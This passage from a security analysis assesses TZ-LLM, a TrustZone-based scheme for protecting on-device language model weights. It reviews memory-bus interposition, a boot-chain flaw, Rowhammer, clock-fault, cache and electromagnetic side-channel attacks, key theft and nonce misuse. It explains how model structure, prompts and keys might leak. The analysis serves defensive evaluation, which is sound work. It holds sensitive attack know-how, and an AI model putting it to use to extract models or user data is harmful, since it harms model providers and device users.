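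In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) examined whether hobbyists could mount such attacks. Earlier research had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000. They built theirs with tweezers, a simple soldering iron and an outdated logic analyser, an instrument that records electrical signals. They could watch only one memory channel, so they changed the operating system to put the data they wanted on that channel. A phone's owner could control Linux in the same way, but not where the TEE places its data.

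### Why the encryption failed

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both TEE.fail and Battering RAM largely to deterministic encryption. The hardware encrypts each block using a key and the block's address, so the same data at the same address produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. An attacker who knows which ciphertext belongs to which value can recognise the value when it appears again. Chuang and colleagues used this to recover signing keys. The signing program repeatedly looked up entries in a table, and they learned the key a few bits at a time by recognising the encrypted entries.

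This method would not work directly on a language model's parameters. AES, the cipher these systems use, encrypts 16 bytes at a time, so one block would hold 16 one-byte parameters. It has

256¹⁶ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸

possible values, far too many for a dictionary. An attacker who starts with a similar public model has fewer possibilities to consider, but still needs the TEE to encrypt each guess at the right address.

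Stealing a key is much easier. If a provider sends the model key only to devices that can prove they are genuine, an attacker who extracts the key a device uses for this proof can write an unprotected program that passes the check and receives the model key. Chuang and colleagues similarly passed the check in NVIDIA's confidential computing while running GPU workloads outside a TEE. They also broke into one machine on the Secret blockchain network and obtained a master key that all the network's validators share. A provider that uses one model key for every phone would be exposed in the same way.

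Battering RAM threatens large amounts of data more directly, because the attacker can get the processor to decrypt the data. Intel says that an optional integrity mode on some newer processors adds protection against this kind of attack. It does not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM as vulnerabilities, because it never promised protection against them. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel takes the same position on the newer attack of that name, and in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigation.

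The server makers exclude physical attacks, as Wang and colleagues do, but with better reason, because a data centre has locks and guards and its customers can choose an operator they trust. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now verify that a machine is in a secure location, or accept only particular processors known to be in one. A phone is in its owner's possession, so a provider that distrusts the owner can't use these defences.

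Intel's older SGX for personal computers had better encryption. It mixed in a value that changed with every write, so writing the same data again produced different ciphertext. But it supported at most 512 MB of encrypted memory, about a sixteenth of what Llama-3-8B needs, and Intel has discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot fix the encryption on current processors with an update.

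Future hardware can largely solve the cold-boot problem, but memory encryption alone may not stop an attacker who watches or alters the memory bus while the phone is running. Memory soldered on top of the processor would make that attack harder on a phone than on a server. The three attacks don't show how much harder, because none was carried out on a phone.

### A boot flaw that requires the phone in hand

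Some attacks need physical access but don't target the memory chips. In March 2026, the cryptocurrency wallet maker Ledger disclosed a flaw in the secure boot chain of some MediaTek phone processors. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Ledger's Donjon security team connected a Nothing CMF Phone 1 to a laptop by USB and broke its basic protections within 45 seconds, before Android had started. The team recovered the phone's PIN, decrypted its storage and extracted the secret phrases that control several cryptocurrency wallets. The Block's *Ledger researchers expose Android flaw enabling wallet seed theft in seconds* (2026) locates the flaw in the phone's firmware.

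TZ-LLM's exclusion of physical attacks doesn't cover this attack, because the attacker doesn't need to read the memory chips. The attack instead breaks the assumption that secure boot guarantees the integrity of the trusted software. If an attacker could use such a flaw to run an altered TEE operating system, that system could decrypt the model key and give them the parameters. Ledger's test did not involve a language model, so it is unknown whether this flaw would allow that.

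Memory encryption would not help here, because the processor would decrypt the memory for the altered software. But the manufacturer can fix the flaw with an update, which it can't do for unencrypted memory. Mohammed reports in *Critical Security Flaw Exposes Millions of MediaTek-Powered Android Phones* that MediaTek has sent patches to phone makers. The patches protect users who install them, but as with flaws in the TEE's operating system, a model thief can choose an unpatched phone.

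### Rowhammer: disturbing memory from software

Other attacks use physical effects but need only software. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses the same rows of memory cells so often that it disturbs the charges in neighbouring rows and flips some of their bits. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used Rowhammer to gain higher privileges through a GPU. The target was an NVIDIA workstation card, whose memory and software differ from a phone's.

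The TZASC can stop Linux from reading secure memory but not from disturbing it electrically. In a Rowhammer attack, an attacker who controls Linux could try to flip bits in secure memory by repeatedly accessing the rows next to it. Most flipped bits in the parameters would only make the model slightly worse. A flipped bit in a page table could be more serious, because it might make the NPU or the LLM TA write to the wrong address. Wang and colleagues don't mention Rowhammer, and their exclusion of attacks on memory confidentiality doesn't clearly cover it.

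TZ-LLM's layout may help because its two contiguous secure regions border Linux's memory mainly at their ends. The TEE could leave a few rows empty there as a buffer, but it would have to move this buffer whenever a region grew. FlexServe can spread a model across about two million separate pages, many of which may share a row with Linux's memory or be next to a row that Linux uses. Leaving empty rows around every page would waste too much memory.

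Memory encryption would make Rowhammer harder to control, since flipping one bit of ciphertext usually scrambles a whole block of data. Without an integrity check, though, the processor would still use the scrambled data.

### Faults from unsafe clock speeds

Software can also cause errors by changing a processor's clock frequency or voltage. In 2017, Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo demonstrated this on an Arm phone with an attack called CLKSCREW. From the ordinary kernel, they made the processor run too fast for its voltage while TrustZone code was running. The resulting errors let them recover an encryption key from TrustZone and make it accept code without a valid signature.

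TZ-LLM leaves control of the NPU's frequency in the REE, which creates the risk to secure jobs noted earlier. CLKSCREW shows that the CPU's settings matter at least as much, because the CPU decrypts the model key and verifies signatures. An attacker who caused the right error in either operation might not need to interfere with the NPU.

Current phones may not be vulnerable to the 2017 attack, since their hardware or firmware may reject unsafe settings. CCA offers a more systematic approach. Arm gives the power management controller as an example of a trusted subsystem, which has its own protected firmware and is isolated from ordinary software. Linux could still request a higher speed, but the controller could reject the request if the voltage was too low. TZ-LLM needs a similar limit on any phone it runs on, even though its threat model excludes physical attacks, because this attacker doesn't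 have to touch the phone.

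## Why side-channel, cryptographic and denial-of-service attacks are excluded

In a side-channel attack, the attacker infers a secret from by-products of a computation, such as its timing, power use or traces in a shared cache. Unlike the direct access, DMA and Iago attacks that TZ-LLM defends against, a side-channel attack can succeed even when the TZASC blocks every forbidden request and the LLM TA works as intended.

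Wang and Oswald distinguish microarchitectural side channels, which arise in parts of the processor such as caches, from physical ones such as power consumption and electromagnetic signals. An attacker can usually exploit a cache from software, but needs equipment near the device to measure electromagnetic signals. In both cases the attacker only observes the computation, whereas Rowhammer and voltage attacks cause errors in it.

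A cache keeps copies of recently used memory close to the processor. TrustZone stops Linux from reading the TEE's entries, but both environments share the same cache space. If an attacker fills part of the cache with their own data and later finds that some of it takes longer to read, the TEE has probably used that part since. The attacker learns roughly which address the TEE used, but not what was stored there.

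A cache attack is most useful when the memory addresses a program accesses depend on a secret. In an ordinary matrix multiplication they don't, because the processor reads every weight in an order that depends only on the matrix's shape. But the embedding table has a separate row for each token, so the address reveals the token. Some encryption software also looks up table entries at positions that depend on the key, and can leak the key this way.

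### The reasons for the exclusion

Wang and colleagues argue that existing side-channel attacks on TrustZone have known mitigations and that the problem is separate from their design. They also know of no public report of a side-channel attack that stole an on-device language model's parameters.

For existing attacks, the paper cites three studies from 2016, all about caches. One of them, TruSpy, is about information leaking from TrustZone's secure world. For mitigations, it cites HybCache and DAWG, two proposals for changing how a processor's cache divides its space. Both need new hardware, so a phone maker can't add them to phones it has already sold, and a given phone may lack them even though researchers know about them.

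The claim that side channels are a separate problem from TZ-LLM's design is partly right. A cache leak would threaten any trusted application, and a better cache would fix it without any change to TZ-LLM. But Wang and colleagues also identify two side channels that the design itself may introduce. Relying on Linux to supply memory exposes the sizes of the model's matrices to it, and relying on Linux to schedule secure NPU jobs exposes their running times. A TEE that reserved all its memory at startup and computed only on the CPU would not expose either in this way.

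The design may also make cache attacks easier, which the paper doesn't discuss. Linux decides when the LLM TA's threads run, so an attacker may be able to interrupt a thread often and examine the cache each time.

Controlled-channel attacks, which are well known on other TEEs, carry over less easily to TrustZone. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, describes how an untrusted operating system follows a program's page faults to see which memory it uses. In TrustZone, the TEE's own operating system manages the LLM TA's page tables, so Linux doesn't handle those faults.

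### What memory requests reveal

Llama-3-8B has matrices of 4,096 by 14,336 parameters. At one byte per parameter, each one needs

4,096 × 14,336 = 58,720,256 bytes ≈ 58.7 MB.

The real request would be slightly larger, because quantised parameters are stored with scaling factors. One common llama.cpp format adds two bytes for every 32 parameters, which brings the total to 62.4 MB.

The size alone doesn't determine the matrix's shape, since an 8,192 by 7,168 matrix takes up the same amount of memory. But the attacker sees the requests for the whole layer.

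| Matrices in one layer | Shape | Size of each, before scaling factors |
|---|---|---|
| Two attention matrices (query and output) | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 MB |
| Two attention matrices (key and value) | 4,096 × 1,024 | 4.2 MB |
| Three feed-forward matrices | 4,096 × 14,336 | 58.7 MB |

An attacker who guesses that the 16.8 MB matrices are square can work out the model's width, 4,096. Dividing the other sizes by this width gives 1,024 and 14,336, and the pattern repeats once for each of the 32 layers. The attacker then knows most of the model's shape but none of its parameters, because the requests don't depend on the values in the matrices.

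TZ-LLM splits large allocations into smaller steps so that more urgent work can interrupt them, which may obscure the boundaries between matrices. But the LLM TA also asks the client application to read each part of the model file, so an attacker in the REE can get the same information from the position and length of each read. Wang and colleagues don't mention this. Hiding the sizes of the memory requests would achieve little if the file reads still revealed them.

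The memory requests also reveal information about the user. The KV cache grows with the prompt, so a request for 64 MiB suggests a prompt of about 512 tokens. In FlexServe, Wu and colleagues use different pairs of models for different tasks, such as Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B for a meeting assistant. Linux supplies the memory there too, so an attacker who recognised the sizes of the two models could guess what the user was doing.

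For a given model, TZ-LLM's parameter requests don't depend on what the prompt says. This holds even for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some groups of parameters, called experts, for each token. TZ-LLM loads all the experts, which Wang and colleagues list as a performance limitation, but this also keeps Linux from seeing which experts a prompt uses. A later version that loaded only the experts it needed could expose that information.

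How much an attacker gains from knowing the structure depends on the model. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Extraction of Deep Learning Models via Side-Channel Attacks on Edge/Endpoint Devices*, studied attackers who copy a model using its answers. Side-channel information about the model made these attacks up to 5.8 times as effective. The gain would probably be smaller for a language model with a published architecture, which the attacker can look up. The sizes could still show which public model a private one came from, giving the attacker a good starting point for an imitation.

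### What job times reveal

Linux knows when it hands over the NPU and when it gets it back. For a 512-token prompt, multiplying by a 4,096 by 14,336 matrix takes

2 × 512 × 4,096 × 14,336 ≈ 60 billion operations,

where the 2 counts a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. The NPU on the test board can do at most 6 trillion operations per second, so the job takes at least 10 milliseconds. A key or value matrix is one-fourteenth the size and could take as little as 0.7 milliseconds. Real jobs are slower than this, but an attacker could easily tell the two apart.

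Wang and colleagues say that the two channels may reveal "model structures, but not parameter values". Whether job times reveal anything about the values depends on the NPU. If it does the same work for all values, the job time depends only on the matrix's shape, but if it skips zeros, jobs finish sooner when the matrix has more of them. *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) describes work on accelerators built from reprogrammable chips, where memory accesses and timing revealed the architecture or weights of two image classifiers, so the claim doesn't hold for every accelerator.

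The paper reports no test of whether a job's running time on the Rockchip NPU depends on the model's weights, but such a test would take little effort. A tester could time the same job many times, first with one fixed set of weights and then with random ones, and compare the times. Side-channel researchers use a similar comparison, called test vector leakage assessment, and usually treat a *t*-statistic above 4.5 as a sign of leakage.

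### Dummy loading and dummy computation

Wang and colleagues suggest hiding the sizes by loading dummy parameters and hiding the times by adding dummy computation. They don't implement either remedy or state its overhead, so the figures below are only rough estimates.

If TZ-LLM padded every matrix in a layer of Llama-3-8B to the size of the largest, each layer would take 411 MB instead of 218 MB, and the 32 layers would take 13.2 GB instead of 7.0 GB. That would leave only 2.8 GB for everything else on a board with 16 GB. Reading the extra 6.2 GB from flash at the board's 2 GB per second would add about three seconds.

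Requesting memory and reading the file in equal blocks, regardless of where each matrix begins and ends, would add much less overhead. This would reveal little more to Linux than the total size, which could be rounded up with dummy data. With 64 MB blocks, rounding up to a whole block would waste less than 64 MB. TZ-LLM already divides its allocations into steps, so this should not be a large change.

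Hiding the job times adds more overhead. During decoding, the NPU spends most of its time fetching weights, so a job's time is roughly proportional to its matrix size. Padding all seven jobs in a layer to the length of the longest would increase their total time by a factor of about 411 ÷ 218 = 1.9. Other apps would also have to wait longer for the NPU.

Adding dummy work of random length would be cheaper but much weaker. *NeuroPlug* (2024), a paper on side channels in NPUs, explains that an attacker can filter out such noise if its average or its minimum is zero. In a 200-token answer, the same type of matrix comes up

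32 × 200 = 6,400 times,

and averaging 6,400 independent measurements makes the random error 80 times smaller. The attacker can also keep asking for more answers.

A provider whose model follows a published architecture might reasonably leave the job times exposed if tests show that these times don't depend on parameter values. Equal blocks add so little overhead that they are worth using anyway.

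### Cache attacks on local language models

Wang and colleagues' claim that nobody has publicly stolen an on-device model's parameters this way needs checking against newer work. Several recent attacks target language models on personal computers and small boards, and most recover text.

*I Know What You Said* (2025) describes an attack that uses the CPU's cache to detect which rows of the embedding table the victim's program reads. If the program reads row *j*, it has just processed token *j*. The attack works even if a GPU does most of the inference. The attacker has to infer the order of the tokens from timing, which is hard for the prompt because the model processes all the prompt's tokens together. Noise also makes the attacker detect false tokens and miss real ones.

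*Detokenization Leaks* (September 2026) describes an attack that monitors the tokenizer library instead and requires fewer assumptions about the victim's software. *SLAC* (August 2026) shows that a program on the CPU of an Apple M-series chip can observe the GPU's reads from the embedding table through a cache shared by the CPU and GPU.

TZ-LLM would block some of these methods. The attack in *Detokenization Leaks* relies on Flush+Reload, which requires the attacker and victim to share memory, such as a single copy of a library. The LLM TA keeps its libraries and embedding table in secure memory, so Linux can't share them. An attack based on competition for cache space doesn't need shared memory, but it would gain the attacker little if the client is an ordinary app, because Linux can already read that app's prompts.

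### An electromagnetic attack on llama.cpp

In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (October 2026), Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues attacked a setup that has much in common with TZ-LLM's. They ran Llama-3.2-1B on a Raspberry Pi 5 using llama.cpp, which is also the basis of the LLM TA. The Pi has Cortex-A76 cores, the same type that Wang and colleagues used for inference.

Researchers placed an electromagnetic probe on the underside of the board, beneath the processor, and recorded the signal while the model's last layer chose each token. They used the recordings to train a program to recognise tokens. The program was 97.2% accurate at identifying which of 50 sensitive words the model had produced.

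Another version of the attack reconstructed the hidden state, the 2,048 activations from which the last layer computes a score for every token. For words missing from the training data, the correct token ranked in the top 100 of 128,256 tokens in 67% of cases. Alhalawani and colleagues also used the hidden state to recover the general meaning of prompts.

This shows that activations can leak from a chip even if no software can read them. But the attack doesn't reveal the model's parameters. Training it requires hidden states from the attacker's own copy of the model, and turning a reconstructed hidden state into tokens requires the model's vocabulary matrix, so someone trying to steal a private model has neither. The experiment also used a fixed clock speed and a hardware signal that marked the right part of each recording, though Alhalawani and colleagues don't assume that a real attacker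 would have that signal.

### Attacks that recovered parameters

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered parameter values from image classifiers running on two of Nvidia's small Jetson boards. They removed the heatsinks and held a probe near the GPU's power supply. They assumed an attacker who knows the model's architecture and inputs and has an identical board to practise on.

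The attack relies on the fact that a chip adds up a long sum in steps:

sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼxⱼ

If the attacker knows the input xⱼ and the previous sum sⱼ₋₁, the weight wⱼ is the only unknown. For each possible value of wⱼ, they predict how the resulting change in the chip's registers would affect the signal and compare the prediction with millions of recordings. The correct value gives the best match, and the attacker moves on to the next weight.

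Horvath and colleagues extracted 9,564 16-bit parameters from two layers on one board, after ten days of recording. On the other board, they extracted 316 8-bit parameters from one layer, after a day of recording. Once they had prepared the recordings, each weight took five or six minutes to compute. They considered a full extraction of their image classifier, which has millions of parameters, beyond their resources but within reach of a well-funded company or state.

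Llama-3-8B is far larger. At five minutes per weight, eight billion weights would take

8 billion × 5 minutes ≈ 76,000 years

on one machine. The work divides easily among many machines, but even 10,000 of them would need more than seven years. The true figure would probably be higher. In layers with more inputs, the GPU combines four 8-bit weights in each step, so the attacker has to test about four billion combinations instead of 256. For image networks, the attacker can isolate one weight by setting the other inputs to zero. A language model takes its inputs from the embedding table, which gives the attacker much less choice.

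A fine-tuned model could be a much easier target. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) points out that low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method of fine-tuning, changes only a small set of weights, so an attacker who has the public model needs to extract only those. For example, applying LoRA with rank 8 to the query and value matrices of Llama-3-8B adds about 3.4 million parameters. If the phone stored them separately and the BarraCUDA rate applied, extracting them would take 32 years on one machine or about four months on 100.

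*Kraken* also makes the extraction more efficient by modeling the energy use of a whole group of GPU threads instead of one, and by combining several measurements that depend on the same weight. A language model multiplies each weight by a number from every token, so a long prompt could supply many such measurements at once. The near-field tests used a small image network on a Jetson board. In a separate test on an RTX 4090 desktop graphics card, the researchers detected signals from a language model 100 cm away, through glass. They describe their analysis of weight leakage at that distance as exploratory.

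### What this means for the claim

Side-channel attacks on phones and specialised accelerators have mostly recovered a model's structure. Huang and colleagues describe one attack that infers the architecture from a power monitor and another, DeepCache, that uses the CPU's cache. They list "optimized weights" among the things DeepCache infers, but describe its purpose as stealing the architecture. *MERCURY* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2023) used remote power measurements to recover architectures from Nvidia's deep learning accelerator, with an error rate below 1%. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025), which is about protecting an accelerator for small devices, cites TPUXtract, a framework for extracting a network's settings.

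| Attack | Target | Access needed | What it aims at or recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *I Know What You Said* | Local language model | Software on the same machine | Text |
| *Detokenization Leaks* | Local language model | Software on the same machine | Text |
| *SLAC* | Language model on an Apple GPU | Software on the CPU | Text |
| Alhalawani and colleagues | Language model on a Raspberry Pi CPU | Probe at the circuit board | Text and activations |
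| MERCURY, by Yan and colleagues | Nvidia deep learning accelerator | Remote power measurement | Structure |
| BarraCUDA, by Horvath and colleagues | Image classifiers on Jetson GPUs | Probe, with the heatsink removed | Thousands of parameter values |
| Kraken, by Horvath and colleagues | Image network on a Jetson GPU | Probe near the chip | Parameter values |

None of these attacks stole a language model's parameters from a phone, and none targeted a phone's NPU. This newer work therefore does not contradict Wang and colleagues' claim. But BarraCUDA had shown two years before their preprint that parameter values themselves can leak from a commercial chip. A large model's main protection against this method is its number of parameters.

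The lack of published thefts is also weak evidence, because few people have looked. According to *When Agents Handle Secrets*, nobody has systematically studied side channels from attention, the KV cache and similar parts of a language model inside a TEE.

### The model key as a target

An attacker who recovers the model key, an AES key of only 16 to 32 bytes, can decrypt the whole model file without having to extract eight billion parameters through a side channel. Researchers have been extracting cryptographic keys through side channels since the 1990s. Wang and colleagues' claim covers only the theft of parameters, so it has little bearing on the risk to the key.

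TZ-LLM gives such an attacker plenty to measure. If it uses AES, with its 16-byte blocks, one complete load of the model takes

7.9 billion ÷ 16 ≈ 490 million

AES operations with the same key. The attacker also knows the ciphertext and can cause the phone to load the model again.

TZ-LLM decrypts data fast enough to suggest that it uses the processor's built-in AES instructions. These instructions don't look up key-dependent entries in memory, so they should prevent the usual cache attack, but they may still emit signals that a probe can detect. A provider could reduce this risk by encrypting each part of the file with a different key, which would give an attacker fewer measurements of each key. The TEE would also have to protect the master key used to derive the others.

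### Cryptographic attacks

A cryptographic attack breaks the cipher, for example by decrypting the model file without the key. Such an attack would defeat any system that stores an encrypted model where the attacker can copy it, including FlexServe and ordinary apps that encrypt their files. TZ-LLM can't do much about this except use a well-tested cipher, so the exclusion is reasonable.

The exclusion of cryptographic attacks shouldn't cover mistakes in how the system uses a sound cipher. Some encryption modes combine the data with a stream of pseudorandom bits derived from the key and a number called a nonce. If a provider encrypted a public model and later its own fine-tuned version with the same key and nonce, the attacker could combine the two encrypted files to cancel out the pseudorandom bits, then use the public model to recover the private one. Wang and colleagues don't say which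 mode they chose or how they manage nonces.

### Denial of service

An attacker who controls Linux can refuse to supply memory, refuse to schedule the LLM TA's threads or, as Wu and colleagues note, shut down the device. No design that relies on Linux for memory and scheduling can prevent this. Stopping the model from running doesn't reveal its parameters, so TZ-LLM can exclude denial of service without weakening its main guarantee.

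An error in the TEE could still leak the model if the provider's app responded by running an unprotected copy in the REE. An attacker could then cause the error on purpose and read that copy from memory. Wang and colleagues don't describe any such fallback. An app that needs a fallback should use a model that the provider doesn't need to keep secret, or send the request to a server.
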